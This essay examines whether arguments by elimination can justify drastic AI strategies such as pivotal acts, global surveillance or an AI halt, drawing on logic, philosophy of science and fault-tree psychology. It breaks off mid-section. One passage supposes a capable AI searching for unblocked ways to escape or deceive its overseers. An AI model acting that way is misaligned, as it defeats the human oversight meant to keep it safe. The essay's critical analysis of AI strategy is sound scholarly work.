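# When Arguments by Elimination Can Justify Drastic AI Strategy Proposals

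## How the argument works and what its premises must show

An argument by elimination lists the courses of action open to someone, rules out all but one, and concludes that they should take the one that remains. In debates about advanced AI, people use such arguments to defend measures that hardly anyone would choose on their own merits. A recent and fairly careful example is Barnett and Scher's *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025). Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research nonprofit whose staff think that building AI far more capable than people in the near future would probably end in human extinction. They describe four ways the world could go. Governments could leave AI companies mostly alone. The United States could race to build the strongest systems and use them to control AI development everywhere. Rival states could hold one another back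 with threats of sabotage. Or countries could together build the means to stop dangerous AI development, and eventually stop it. Barnett and Scher judge that the first three carry an unacceptable risk of catastrophe, so they recommend the fourth.

An argument's option set is the set of courses of action it considers. A drastic option is one that has very large, hard-to-reverse losses or seriously breaches ordinary legal or moral limits. Three debates about drastic options rely heavily on elimination.

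A pivotal act is a single large action that stops anyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. People usually imagine carrying it out with a powerful AI. In his essay *AGI Ruin*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2022) argues that developers of artificial general intelligence (AI with abilities at least as broad as a person's) will need such an act, because every gentler measure he considers leaves someone else free to build the lethal system months or a few years later.

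The debate about global surveillance starts from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). The hypothesis is that continued technological development will make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless policing or global governance becomes far stronger. Bostrom leaves open whether this is true, but argues that if some discovery let individuals kill hundreds of millions of people with readily available materials, only real-time surveillance of the whole world could give general protection.

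A halt is an enforced stop to the development of more capable AI, usually by international agreement, whereas a slowdown only reduces the pace. Barnett and Scher call a halt the most credible path to avoiding extinction, but concede it would be difficult to implement and would delay AI's benefits.

### The logical form

Without its subject matter, the argument has four lines:

> A or B or C.
>
> Not A.
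>
> Not B.
>
> So C.

The letters stand for statements, and "or" means that at least one of them is true. Logicians call this pattern a disjunctive syllogism. It is valid, meaning that the conclusion must be true if the premises are. If at least one of the three statements is true, and A and B are false, then C must be true. This holds for any subject and any number of statements. It also holds however strange C is, which explains the pattern's appeal to people defending strange conclusions. Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise.

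Often the premise to reject is that the list of options is exhaustive. A list is exhaustive if it includes every possibility that matters to the conclusion, and wrongly treating a short list as exhaustive is what textbooks call a false dilemma. In *Something Called the 'False Dilemma Fallacy' (FDF)*, Conces and Walters (2023) give the example of a speaker who argues that Sweden and Finland can either remain vulnerable to Russia or join NATO, that they cannot remain vulnerable, and that they must therefore join NATO. The speaker omits a third option, which is for the two countries to rewrite their own 2014 defence plan so that an attack on one counts as an attack on both. Once that option is on the list, ruling out continued vulnerability no longer shows that they must join NATO.

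Conces and Walters conclude that the fault is one of logical form, since the argument with the longer list is invalid. Tomić (2024), in *Is False Dilemma Really a Formal Fallacy?*, replies that the argument with the longer list is a different argument. The speaker's own argument remains valid and has an incomplete premise; by adding material to premises, one could make any valid argument look like a formal fallacy. (Tomić would also keep the name "false dilemma" for a related pattern, in which each alternative leads to a consequence of its own, and would call the NATO case a false disjunctive syllogism.)

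Tomić has the stronger position in this exchange. In practice, checking the steps of the argument will not reveal the fault, so someone has to know the subject well enough to name the missing option. Conces and Walters are right, though, that an omission does not by itself make the "or" premise false. The right answer may still be on the short list, but the omission removes the reason for thinking so.

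### Eliminating explanations and eliminating actions

Elimination owes much of its prestige to science and detective fiction, where people use it to find out what is true. Sherlock Holmes held that once the impossible is ruled out, "whatever remains, however improbable, must be the truth". In *Meta-Empirical Support for Eliminative Reasoning*, McCoy (2021) divides the method into two steps, listing the possible explanations and then striking out those that the evidence disfavours. One of his examples is Einstein's search for the law of gravity. Einstein began with a family of equations that make gravitation proportional to the energy and momentum of matter. Only one of them met his requirements, which were that the equation hold in the same form in all coordinate systems, agree with Newton's theory in the conditions where that theory works, and respect the conservation of energy and momentum.

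McCoy thinks that philosophers have justified eliminating hypotheses much better than they have justified drawing up the initial list. Still, a list of explanations has an advantage over a list of plans, because for many questions it is fair to assume that one of the explanations is true. The philosopher John Norton, whose account McCoy quotes, includes this assumption in his definition, in which the investigator starts from a universe of hypotheses, "one of which is posited as true". For example, if a man is dead, something must have caused his death, so if the list of possible causes is complete and only poison remains, he died of poison.

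A patient's disease may have no cure. A doctor could show that every existing treatment but one is useless and still have learned nothing about whether the last one works. Likewise, every action on a list may fail, so ruling out all but one doesn't show that the remaining one will work.

Suppose a detective knows that exactly one of three people is guilty, and gives the butler a 50% chance, the cook 30% and the gardener 20%. If the butler has an alibi, the cook goes up to 60% and the gardener to 40%. If the cook has one too, the gardener goes to 100%. The remaining suspects become more likely to be guilty because the chances must add up to 100%. The chances that various plans would work have no such fixed total, so ruling out one plan need not raise the chances of the others. If a drastic plan has a 12% chance of working, proof that regulation would fail leaves it at 12%, or perhaps lowers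 it, since whatever defeated regulation (hostile governments, say, or too little time) may defeat the drastic plan as well.

All this is hard to see in the four-line form because "A or B or C" can mean two things when the letters stand for plans. It can mean that one of the plans will work. In that case, if A and B will not work, it follows that C will, but nobody has given any reason to think that one of the plans must work. It can also mean that people will end up carrying out one of the plans, which is easy to grant as long as doing nothing is on the list. But people may carry out a plan that will not work, so showing that A will not work does not rule it out. To get from this second reading to "people should carry out C", the arguer needs a further principle about how to choose when every plan may fail.

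### The premises of a practical version

A sound case for a drastic option rests on five premises.

1. **The list is complete enough.** The proponent has to give a reason to think that no omitted option, including a mixture of listed ones, would do better than the drastic one.
2. **Each rival fails.** This takes a definition of failure, and evidence that even the best version of each rival would fail in that sense.
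3. **The drastic option fails less.** This takes an estimate of its own chance of success, in the hands of the people who would really carry it out, by the same standard that the proponent applied to the rivals.
4. **Its costs are worth bearing.** This takes an account of the harm the drastic option would do, both if it worked and if it did not, set against the disaster it would make less likely.
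5. **Acting now beats waiting.** This takes an estimate of what delay would cost, and of the chance that better information or a better option would arrive in the meantime.

In *The Most Common Bad Argument In These Parts*, Bostock (2025) accepts reasoning from a list when the list covers every case, or at least most of the probability. His model is a proof that reduces a problem to exactly 523 cases and then checks them all. Such a complete list is hard to produce outside mathematics, and nobody has one for AI policy.

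Whether a rival proposal "fails" depends largely on the definition of failure. For Yudkowsky, a measure fails if somebody else can still build a lethal AI a little later. An agreement among the leading developers to hold back fails by that standard, because weaker developers eventually catch up. The same agreement might pass a looser standard, on which a measure succeeds if it improves the odds. Either standard is defensible, but anyone who applies the strict one to regulation must also apply it to the drastic option.

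The premise that the drastic option is less likely to fail than the alternatives is the easiest to overlook. In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions*, an essay against AI developers planning pivotal acts, Critch (2022) reports meeting at least a dozen people who seriously held that AI laboratories should shut down their competitors by force, "because otherwise it won't get done". Even if the alternatives would fail, it doesn't follow that force would succeed. A reader who commented on the essay made a better argument for the proponents, saying that some of them, perhaps most, would admit that a pivotal act is unlikely to succeed but think regulation is even less likely to. This position is coherent and may be true, but evidence against regulation is not enough to establish it.

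Bostrom gives an unusually explicit definition of devastation, which covers any event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global GDP that lasts over a decade. He chose a level short of extinction because he wanted to know whether the consequences of carrying on as before would be bad enough to outweigh reasonable objections to drastic change.

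Barnett and Scher want governments to start building what they call an Off Switch, the technical, legal and institutional means to halt AI development on demand, but they expect the halt itself to come later. It is much easier to argue for having these means ready than for using them today. Delay can also be dangerous, however. Bostrom points out that in some scenarios a surveillance system would have to be in place before anyone invents the technology it guards against, so people who waited for proof would act too late.

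### Comparing instead of eliminating

The missing principle is that one should choose the option with the highest expected value, counting "keep looking" as one of the options. An option's expected value is the average worth of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. If only survival mattered, this would mean choosing the option with the best chance of survival.

Suppose, using invented figures, that regulation offers a 10% chance of survival, safety research (technical work on making AI systems do what people intend) offers 15%, and a drastic option offers 12%. An arguer decides to reject any option with less than a 50% chance. She rejects regulation, then safety research, and adopts the drastic option because it is the only one left. But the drastic option is also below 50%, and she never tested it against that threshold. The same procedure would have led her to safety research,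 or even to regulation, the worst of the three, if she had left it until last. If she had compared the three figures with each other, she would have chosen safety research whatever order she considered them in.

Rubinstein and Salant (2006), in *A model of choice from lists*, describe a person who, like her, considers options one at a time and takes the first that reaches a threshold or, if none does, the last on the list. They take this idea, usually called satisficing, from the economist Herbert Simon. They show that such a person chooses as if all satisfactory options were equally good and all unsatisfactory options were equally bad. This is what went wrong in the example, where the 50% threshold led her to treat 10% and 15% as equally unsatisfactory.

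*Modeling Managerial Search Behavior based on Simon's Concept of Satisficing* (2021) quotes passages in which Simon suggests that when nothing satisfies people, they lower their standard or broaden the set of options. Either change would solve the arguer's problem. If she lowers the standard one point at a time for all three options, safety research is the first to meet it. Broadening the set is what "keep looking" means.

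If survival is not the only thing that matters, the option with the best chance of survival may not be the best choice. Suppose the drastic option's chance rises to 17%, against 15% for safety research. Let survival with present freedoms intact be worth 100, extinction 0, and the world left by a successful drastic option 80. The drastic option then has an expected value of 0.17 × 80 = 13.6, against 0.15 × 100 = 15 for safety research. It comes out ahead only if the world it leaves behind is worth more than about 88. Many people who fear extinction would put the figure at 95 or higher, and the rule would then favour the drastic option, so it is not biased against extreme measures.

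The same arithmetic applies to "keep looking". In the original figures, the best option offers 15%. Suppose that another year of searching would take one percentage point off every existing option but bring a one-in-ten chance of finding a plan that offers 40%. Waiting then gives 0.9 × 14% + 0.1 × 40% = 16.6%, which is better than acting at once. If the year takes off four points instead, waiting gives 0.9 × 11% + 0.1 × 40% = 13.9%, which is worse. The two choices are equally good when the year takes off just under three points.

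Nobody has figures this exact for pivotal acts, surveillance or a halt, so a proponent could fairly object that a three-point gap between two guesses means nothing. But this objection does not justify the threshold. If nobody can tell 12% from 15%, the options are tied on their chances of success and the choice depends on their downsides, where a drastic option starts at a disadvantage.

Elimination and comparison give the same answer about survival when the rival options' chances are so close to zero that any real chance would beat them. Yudkowsky writes as though the milder measures' chances are that low. But he also thinks nobody is on course to make an AI safe to use if it is strong enough for a pivotal act, so by his own account the chances of the last option on the list are not far from zero either.

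## Whether the list of options is complete

Yudkowsky could be right about every measure he considers and still have missed one that would work. Anyone can raise this objection to any list, so it is weak until someone estimates how likely it is that a good option is missing. Philosophers of science have studied the same problem with lists of theories, and part of what they learned also applies to lists of plans.

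### Incomplete lists of theories

Philosophers use the term "eliminative induction" for arguments by elimination in science. Its defenders include Philip Kitcher, John Earman and John Norton. Norton advises beginning with a very large list that rests on weak and uncontroversial assumptions, so that one can be confident it includes the right theory. McCoy replies that size cannot be all that matters. A list of every logically possible theory certainly contains the true one, but no amount of evidence will narrow it to a single entry, and a list short enough to narrow may omit the true theory. The investigator therefore has to know how long the list should be, and McCoy finds no principled way to determine this in Norton's work. Another defender, Jon Dorling, suggested that the starting list could come from an earlier round of elimination, but that round would have needed a starting list too.

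According to Earman, general relativity had no serious rival for decades after Einstein arrived at it, largely because hardly anyone tried to construct one. When physicists began to look in earnest, they found a "zoo" of alternatives, and Earman concluded that earlier physicists had lacked good grounds for thinking general relativity very probable. The theory has since done better than those alternatives in test after test, so Einstein's conclusion was right even though his list of options was incomplete.

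Bas van Fraassen gave the best-known statement of this worry in 1989, when he attacked inference to the best explanation, the practice of believing whichever available hypothesis would best explain the evidence. The winner, he wrote, "may well be the best of a bad lot". He argued that believing it requires a prior reason to think the truth is more likely to be on the list than off it. Dellsén, in *Reactionary Responses to the Bad Lot Objection*, examines three prominent attempts to show that the objection is confused. He finds that none works and thinks that defenders of the inference should restate it instead. Davey (2024), in *There Are No Bad Lots, Only Bad Formulations*, does this by requiring justified beliefs about the whole set of easily available explanations before anyone draws the inference, which postpones it until fairly late in an inquiry. By Davey's rule, elimination arguments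 about AI strategy may be premature, since the field is young. Proponents could answer that the disaster may come before the field matures.

Van Fraassen's objection is weaker against plans than against theories. A scientist with a bad lot of theories can decline to believe any of them, but a government cannot avoid having some AI policy, since leaving the companies alone is one. If every known option is poor, the least poor may still be the right choice. The objection still counts against the stronger claim that no better option exists, and proponents of a drastic plan need something close to that claim when they ask people to accept irreversible losses.

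Kyle Stanford, another philosopher of science, argues from the historical record that scientists' lists of possible theories are usually incomplete. They omit unconceived alternatives, which are possibilities that nobody in the discussion has thought of. In the nineteenth century, Charles Darwin, Francis Galton and August Weismann each proposed a theory of heredity, but none of them thought of gene regulation, the switching on and off of the same genes in different cells. Stanford's entry *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives mechanics as another example. The evidence people had for Aristotle's mechanics also supported Descartes's, which nobody had yet conceived, and the same happened with Newton and his successors. Stanford infers that scientists are probably missing equally good theories today. He concedes that history offers only fallible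 evidence for this, and he has many critics.

Konstantinou (2022), in *Kyle Stanford, "The Problem of Unconceived Alternatives"*, explains that Stanford accepts elimination wherever people can be reasonably certain they have considered all the likely alternatives, and that he thinks the problem of unconceived alternatives is worst for theories about the most remote parts of nature. Konstantinou objects that "likely" is vague, and adds that quick communication and specialisation have made scientists more reliable.

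AI strategy is hard to place on this scale. Planners work with familiar tools such as laws, treaties, subsidies and inspections, so they are less ignorant of their options than Darwin was of heredity. But they are combining these tools for a technology with no close precedent, and combinations are easy to miss.

Kitcher answered worries about merely possible rivals to a theory by saying that critics should produce one, and scientists would then consider whether it was serious. This policy is sensible for beliefs, because a physicist who trusts a theory until a better one turns up can easily change her mind. But a government that has bombed another country's data centres cannot undo the bombing when someone thinks of a better plan a year later, so advocates of bombing should do some of the searching for alternatives beforehand.

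The philosopher James Woodward (2024), in *Explanation, Truth and Structural Realism*, is more confident that lists can be completed. His version of the argument requires an exhaustive list and evidence against every entry but one. He replies to Stanford that scientists need not wait for unconceived alternatives to turn up, because they can generate alternatives systematically and look for evidence that tells them apart. Narrower claims also make the list easier to complete. Newton's theory has far fewer possible rivals if it is read only as a claim about how forces depend on masses and distances, at low speeds and in weak gravity, than if it is read as a theory of what gravity ultimately is.

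Woodward (2025), in *The Place of Explanation in Scientific Inquiry*, shows how scientists can exclude theories that nobody has written down. Physicists use a framework that describes a wide range of theories of gravity by a few measurable quantities and principles. One of these is the equivalence principle, which implies that all bodies fall alike in a gravitational field. Experiments that confirm it exclude every theory that denies it, including those nobody has conceived. Similarly, if researchers assign a treatment at random and the treated patients recover faster, a third factor, known or unknown, is unlikely to have produced both the treatment and the recovery.

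This has limits even in physics. In UC Irvine's *The Nature and Limits of Eliminative Reasoning*, the abstract of a 2026 talk, the philosopher Chris Smeenk says that each elimination in tests of general relativity finds the best-fitting account for only one range of conditions, where quite different fundamental theories may give similar results. Tests under other conditions can distinguish between these theories, but only because a candidate theory connects the different ranges. He thinks elimination is fragile where such connections are few.

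AI strategy has no known counterpart to the equivalence principle, no measurable property that would let one test rule out a whole class of policies. The nearest substitute is a general argument, for instance that any agreement without inspections will fail because states will cheat. Such an argument is only as strong as its generalisation about states. Woodward says that people who have no grounds for thinking that conditions like his hold "are not entitled to believe" that their current explanation is true.

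### What a failed search shows

McCoy compares the search for alternative theories to an Easter egg hunt. If children search a limited area thoroughly and find nothing, there are probably few eggs left in it. In *The No Alternatives Argument*, Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014) work out when this kind of reasoning supports a theory. One of their examples is the Higgs mechanism, which physicists trusted for decades before they could test it directly, because nobody had found another way to explain the data.

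Their model has four variables. T is the claim that the theory agrees with all past and future observations. F is the fact that scientists have looked for an alternative and found none. Y is the number of alternatives that exist. D is the difficulty of finding them, which includes the scientists' cleverness and resources. The proof needs these assumptions:

- Anyone who already knew how many alternatives exist would learn nothing more about T from F.
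- The difficulty of the search is independent of the number of alternatives.
- The chance of finding nothing never rises as the number of alternatives grows, and never falls as the difficulty grows.
- The chance that the theory is right never rises as the number of alternatives grows.
- For at least two numbers of alternatives, both of them possible, the larger number really does lower both chances.

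It follows that F raises the probability of T. Write yᵢ for the probability that there are i alternatives, dⱼ for the probability that the difficulty is j, fᵢⱼ for the chance of finding nothing in that case, and tᵢ for the chance that the theory is right if there are i alternatives. Then

> P(T and F) − P(T) × P(F) = ½ Σ dⱼ yᵢ yₖ (tᵢ − tₖ)(fᵢⱼ − fₖⱼ)

where the sum runs over all i, j and k. If k is larger than i, neither bracket is negative. If k is smaller, neither is positive. Their product is therefore never below zero, and the last assumption makes it positive at least once. The result holds even for someone who suspects that there are infinitely many alternatives, as long as she is not certain of it.

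The theorem gives the direction of the change but not its size. Failing to find alternatives also makes it more likely that the problem is hard, and it may support that conclusion more strongly than it supports the theory. Dawid and colleagues accept that this weakens the argument and suggest looking at a field's record. If similar theories in the same research programme have repeatedly made correct predictions, there are probably few alternatives in that area. Tushar Menon has objected that the argument is significant only if one starts with implausibly tuned probabilities. Dawid replies in *Does the No Alternatives Argument Need Gerrymandering to Be Significant?* that the required probabilities are plausible in a successful research field. AI strategy has no comparable record of success.

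The assumption about t is also doubtful for plans. A theory with few rivals is more likely to be right because scientists had fewer wrong theories to settle on. But a drastic plan may have the same chance of working whether it has no good rivals or ten. If so, tᵢ − tₖ is zero in every term, and a failed search for alternatives does not raise the plan's chance of success. The failed search is still evidence that few good alternatives exist, which is what matters for whether the list is complete.

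How strong is this evidence? Let q be the probability, before the search, that a good option exists outside the list. Let m be the chance that the search would miss it if it did. If no such option exists, the search certainly finds nothing. So the total chance of finding nothing is qm + (1 − q), and qm is the part of it in which a good option exists after all. Once the search has found nothing, the probability that a good option exists is

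> qm / (qm + 1 − q)

Suppose q is 0.5, so 50 out of 100 such cases contain a good unlisted option. If m is 0.8, the search misses 40 of those 50, and it also finds nothing in the 50 cases without one. A good unlisted option therefore exists in 40 of the 90 cases where the search finds nothing, or 44%. If m is 0.1, such an option exists in 5 of 55 cases, or 9%. This percentage is the probability of the catch-all entry, "something not on this list".

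A failed search multiplies the odds that a good option exists by m, the probability that the search would miss such an option if there were one. If the odds start even and two independent searches fail, each with a 50% chance of missing a good option, the odds fall to one to four, a probability of 20%. The probability is 33% after the first search, and it stays there if the second search only goes over the same ground.

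Usually nobody knows m, the chance that a search will miss a good option that exists. Suppose someone is 90% sure that a good option exists and thinks the search is equally likely to be easy (m = 0.1) or hard (m = 0.9). After a failed search, her confidence that the option exists drops only to 82%, while her confidence that the search was hard rises from 50% to 83%. Someone who shares her view of the difficulty but initially gave the option a 10% chance of existing ends at about 5%. Both have updated correctly, but they still disagree widely about whether a good option exists, which is central to the choice. Much of the disagreement between proponents of drastic options and their critics may come from similar differences in their initial beliefs.

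There are several reasons to think m is large in AI strategy. Many of the people who have searched longest know one another, read the same essays and share assumptions about how AI will develop, so their searches are far from independent. Good options may be among the many possible mixtures of partial measures, or may depend on technical tools and political moods that do not exist yet. Searchers can also find a good option and reject it too quickly, which counts as a miss in the formula.

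Lists of options in this field also change quickly. In one of the four scenarios that Barnett and Scher weighed in 2025, states deter each other's AI projects by threatening sabotage. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang first set out that strategy in full in *Superintelligence Strategy*, in March of that year, and a list from 2022 would probably have lacked it. Barnett and Scher think the strategy is too dangerous, so the example is evidence that lists grow, but not that the added options are good.

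Governments, companies and universities all have reasons to want a cheap way of making AI safe, and whoever found one would probably become famous. The more the people looking for one differ in training and assumptions, the smaller m becomes.

Two groups can roughly estimate how many options are missing by listing AI policies independently and comparing their lists. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in a similar way, by marking and releasing one catch and counting the marked fish in the next. If each group names 20 policies and 16 are on both lists, the estimated total is 20 × 20 / 16 = 25, of which they have found 24. If only 4 are on both lists, the estimated total is 100, of which they have found 36. If the groups overlook the same policies, their lists will overlap more and the estimate will be too low, so they should have as little in common as possible.

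### Exhaustive free association

In *The Most Common Bad Argument In These Parts* (October 2025), J Bostock criticizes people who assume without checking that their list of options is complete. He calls this mistake exhaustive free association. Someone rules out A, B, C and D, cannot think of another possibility, and treats the matter as settled. The association is free because the arguer used no method to produce the list and stopped when they ran out of ideas. Bostock grants that this often works for familiar matters. Someone who has been to plenty of parties, for example, can list what a party needs. He thinks the habit persists partly because it wins debates. A critic who suggests three alternatives and hears a prepared answer to each seems to have lost, and "there is probably something neither of us has thought of" sounds weak in reply.

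His example about AI is a group of tournament forecasters who put the probability that AI would kill everyone very low, at less than 1% as he remembers it. By his account, they considered pandemics, nuclear war and chemical weapons, and judged that none of these would kill everyone. They left out other possibilities, such as an AI that takes over the whole supply chain and whose industry heats the atmosphere to 150°C as a side effect. A participant in the tournament disputes this account in the comments. According to this participant, most of the forecasters never got to listing methods, because they could not see how AI would become powerful enough to make that worthwhile.

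A list like the one Bostock describes goes through known types of disaster. Another commenter thinks one should instead list the conditions people need to stay alive, such as farmland, clean water and breathable air, and ask whether an AI could take each of them away. The same change would improve lists of policies. One could list what a developer of dangerous AI needs (chips, electricity, skilled staff, money, legal permission), rather than existing proposals, and ask who could withhold each item and how.

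Bostock admits that his complaint is a very general counter-argument. One can raise it against nearly any reasoning from a list outside mathematics, including good reasoning. By the formula, even a limited search that finds nothing lowers the probability that a good option exists, unless m is exactly 1. A critic who gives a failed search no weight is therefore assuming that it had no chance of success. Bostock similarly concedes that a person whose first three ideas fail immediately should expect less from the fourth. A third commenter defends explicit lists as a starting point. Forecasters have to make some allowance for what they have not thought of, and can seldom explain how large it should be. A forecaster whose final figure is close to the one from her list may have made this allowance and judged it to be small.

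The error is worst when an opponent is looking for the gap. Suppose a bank vault has twenty ways in and the owners have blocked nineteen. If flood water is equally likely to come in by any of the twenty, the omission matters one time in twenty, but a burglar who tries them all gets in every time. Security workers who block each attack they can imagine are in the same position as the owners, and Bostock counts their reasoning as exhaustive free association too. This helps proponents of drastic options, because many milder measures work by blocking the ways a hostile AI might escape or deceive people, and a sufficiently capable AI would look for a way that nobody had blocked.

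A burglar may look for a door that a safety plan leaves unblocked, but nobody is looking to exploit a gap in a list of policies. If the list omits a good policy, the only harm is that people forgo its benefits. So it is consistent to distrust a safety plan that consists of nineteen blocked doors and still give a long, failed search for better policies some weight, which depends on m.

### Lists that are complete by definition

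A list of options is always exhaustive if it consists of a property and its negation, such as "governments halt AI development" and "governments do not halt AI development". But the second option covers everything from complete freedom for AI companies to strict licensing, legal liability and an agreed slowdown. Its chance of leading to survival depends on which of these policies people would adopt, so nobody can estimate it from the label.

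Dellsén discusses the same difficulty with an example about explanations. Someone comes home to find the lock broken, the furniture overturned and valuables missing. The hypothesis that somebody broke in explains all this, while the hypothesis that nobody broke in explains none of it because it leaves open what did happen. If people compared explanations with their bare negations, nearly every explanation would win, including the bad ones. A detailed plan for a halt has a similar advantage over "no halt", because the plan specifies inspectors, budgets and a timetable, while "no halt" leaves open what would happen instead.

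Splitting the list further makes the entries more definite and easier to assess, but it also leaves more of them to rule out. If we also ask whether a measure binds every country and whether it relies on force, the list has eight entries, which still cover every case. Ten yes-or-no questions would give 1,024. Some entries will be empty or absurd, but others will describe policies that nobody has proposed, which is a good reason to split the list this way.

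To rule out an entry that covers a whole class of options, the arguer needs a reason that applies to everything in the class. A sound argument that any voluntary agreement must collapse would rule out voluntary agreements, but three examples of failed agreements would not. Yudkowsky tries to rule out a whole class this way when he claims that no AI weak enough to be safe could carry out a pivotal act. Arguments that cover the whole entry are harder to find when the entry is broader.

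### One world or none

After the United States destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, many scientists and writers concluded that only a world government could prevent a nuclear war that would ruin civilisation. In 1946 the Federation of American Scientists published *One World or None*, a popular book of essays by Albert Einstein, Niels Bohr, Robert Oppenheimer and others. In articles from 1945 and 1946, the philosopher Bertrand Russell argued for an international authority with a monopoly of atomic weapons, and he was willing to press the Soviet Union to join even at the risk of war. Some people wanted to attack the Soviet Union before it had a bomb. Between them, these writers left three possibilities: world government, preventive war or atomic ruin.

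Russell gave an unusually explicit list in his 1950 essay "The Future of Mankind". He wrote that "unless something quite unforeseeable occurs", the century would bring the end of human life, a return to barbarism after a catastrophic fall in population, or a single government with a monopoly of all the major weapons. That exception is a catch-all, but Russell gave it no probability and did not use it in his reasoning.

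None of the three had happened by 2000. The Soviet Union rejected the American plan for international control of atomic energy in 1946 and tested its own bomb in 1949. The United States did not attack. The two sides built large arsenals and deterred each other. They later set up a direct line between their leaders, signed a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons and agreed to limits on missiles. Nine states now have nuclear weapons, and nobody has used one in war since 1945.

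People had already thought of deterrence in 1946. The strategist Bernard Brodie wrote that year in *The Absolute Weapon* that the chief purpose of the armed forces had been to win wars and would from then on have to be to avert them. People who said "one world or none" knew that states might go on arming against one another, and they counted this as a route to "none". So their mistake, if they made one, was mainly in ruling an option out, though things they had not thought of contributed to it. Few people in 1946 foresaw two technologies that later made armed rivalry safer. Submarines that carry nuclear missiles let a country strike back after losing everything on land, which removes much of an enemy's reason to strike first. Satellites let each side count the other's missiles well enough to sign treaties about them.

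They may not have been mistaken. Humanity would be expected to survive this long if the danger was always small, but it could also plausibly have survived a considerable danger by luck. With a 1% chance of nuclear war each year, the chance of getting through 80 years is 0.99^80, or about 45%. With a 0.1% chance each year, it is 92%. Eighty years without a nuclear war therefore favour the lower figure by only about two to one, and at 1% a year a war in the next seventy years is slightly more likely than not. The record is much stronger evidence against the most alarming estimates, since at 5% a year the chance of lasting this long would have been under 2%.

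Some of those years came close to disaster. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy put the chance of war at between one in three and even, according to his aide Theodore Sorensen. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov had to judge whether a satellite warning of incoming American missiles was real, and correctly reported a false alarm. There is also a selection problem, because nobody would be here to count the years if a nuclear war had killed everyone. Philosophers disagree about how much this should weaken the evidence. Russell's prediction about the twentieth century was wrong, but the undated claim that in the long run there will be one world or none is still open.

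The historical record counts more strongly against the advocates of preventive war, who would have accepted a certain war to avoid a probable one. Even if the risk of nuclear war was 1% a year, they would have given up a 45% chance of avoiding it for the next eighty years, which was longer than most people then alive had left to live. In their favour, a war in 1946 would probably have killed far fewer people than one in 1980, when each side had thousands of thermonuclear weapons.

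## Why people miss options and imagine others that do not exist

Nobody can fairly blame the planners of 1946 for failing to foresee submarines that carry nuclear missiles. But people also overlook options they know enough to think of. Since the 1970s, psychologists have measured how much people leave out when they list possibilities, and how well they sense that something is missing.

### Missing branches

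Engineers draw fault trees to work out how a machine might fail. The main branches are broad kinds of fault, and each divides into more specific ones. In *Fault Trees* (1978, reprinted 2012), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein tested whether people notice when branches are missing. Some college students saw a full tree of reasons why a car might not start, with six named branches (battery, starting system, ignition system, fuel system, other engine problems and mischief) and a seventh for all other problems. Others saw a pruned tree with only three of the named branches. The instructions warned everyone that the named categories probably didn't cover every possibility. Each student then imagined 100 delays caused by a car that would not start, and divided them among the branches.

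Students with the full tree put 7.8% of the failures under "all other problems" and another 39% under starting, ignition and mischief. Students whose tree lacked those three branches should therefore have put 46.8% under "all other problems", six times as much. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) reports that the figure only doubled. The students assigned roughly four fifths of the failures from the missing branches to the branches they could still see. A second study found the same result, and people with a pruned tree also gave lower estimates of how often cars fail to start.

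Professional mechanics, who averaged about 15 years' experience, were almost as insensitive to the missing branches. However, in *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, people who knew more about the subject were more accurate and less biased than people who knew less, though they too adjusted only partly.

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations for why people underestimate the probability of causes left out of a fault tree. People may find it harder to recall causes that nobody has shown them. They may file a missing cause under a remaining branch, because the boundaries between branches are vague. Or they may trust whoever drew the tree to have included the main causes. Russo and Kolzow concluded that difficulty with recall broadly threatens such estimates, and that vague boundaries sometimes add to the problem. Trust would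 have been the most reasonable of the three, since a competent engineer's tree probably does include the main causes. But it is a poor reason to rely on a list of policies when the person who compiled it is arguing for the last one.

Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, offer a more general account, in which people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so that two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. If someone compares a hypothesis H with an alternative A, her judged probability of H is

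> s(H) / (s(H) + s(A))

where s, the support for a description, is the strength of the evidence for it that comes to her mind. Unpacking a description into parts usually brings more evidence to mind. For example, people give a higher probability to death from "heart disease, cancer or other natural causes" than to death from "natural causes".

Someone's estimate of whether any mild AI policy would prevent disaster can change without new facts when one of the possibilities is described in more detail. Suppose she assigns support of 2 to the hypothesis that some mild policy would work and 8 to the hypothesis that none would, which gives the mild policies 20%. A colleague then asks her to consider licensing, liability law, limits on chip sales and any other mild policy separately. If she assigns them support of 1.5, 1, 1 and 0.5, the total is 4 and her estimate rises to 4/12, or 33%. If the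 colleague had instead described several ways mild policies could fail, and this had raised the support for failure from 8 to 14, her estimate would have fallen to 2/16, or 12.5%.

People might raise their estimates because they take the unpacked list as a hint from the experimenter. Tversky and Koehler tested this by asking people to take the last digit of their telephone number and estimate the percentage of couples with that many children. The digit was random, so people could not have taken it as a hint, yet the average estimates for the different digits still added up to more than 100%. This also shows that unpacked estimates can be too high, so we cannot find the true probability of the catch-all by splitting it into more and more parts.

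Later work has qualified the theory. Its formula requires the judged probabilities of two rival hypotheses to add up to 100%. Idson, Krantz and colleagues, in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, found totals above and below 100% and proposed an extension of the theory to explain them. Sloman and colleagues (2004), in *Typical Versus Atypical Unpacking and Superadditive Probability Judgment*, found that unpacking can even lower an estimate if the examples are unusual. People judged death from "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis or any other disease" less likely than death from disease. So an author who illustrates "other policies" with two or three eccentric proposals may make readers less confident in the whole category than if she had given no examples.

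### Plans that people fail to think of

The psychologist Charles Gettys and his colleagues at the University of Oklahoma asked people to produce their own lists, rather than judge someone else's as in the fault-tree experiments. *Research and Theory on Predecision Processes* (Gettys, 1983) reviews six years of this work. In the best-known experiment, students imagined that they sat on a committee to relieve the university's parking shortage. They had unlimited time and wrote down every idea, good or bad. The researchers pooled the ideas, and other people rated them on a scale where the best idea scored 100.

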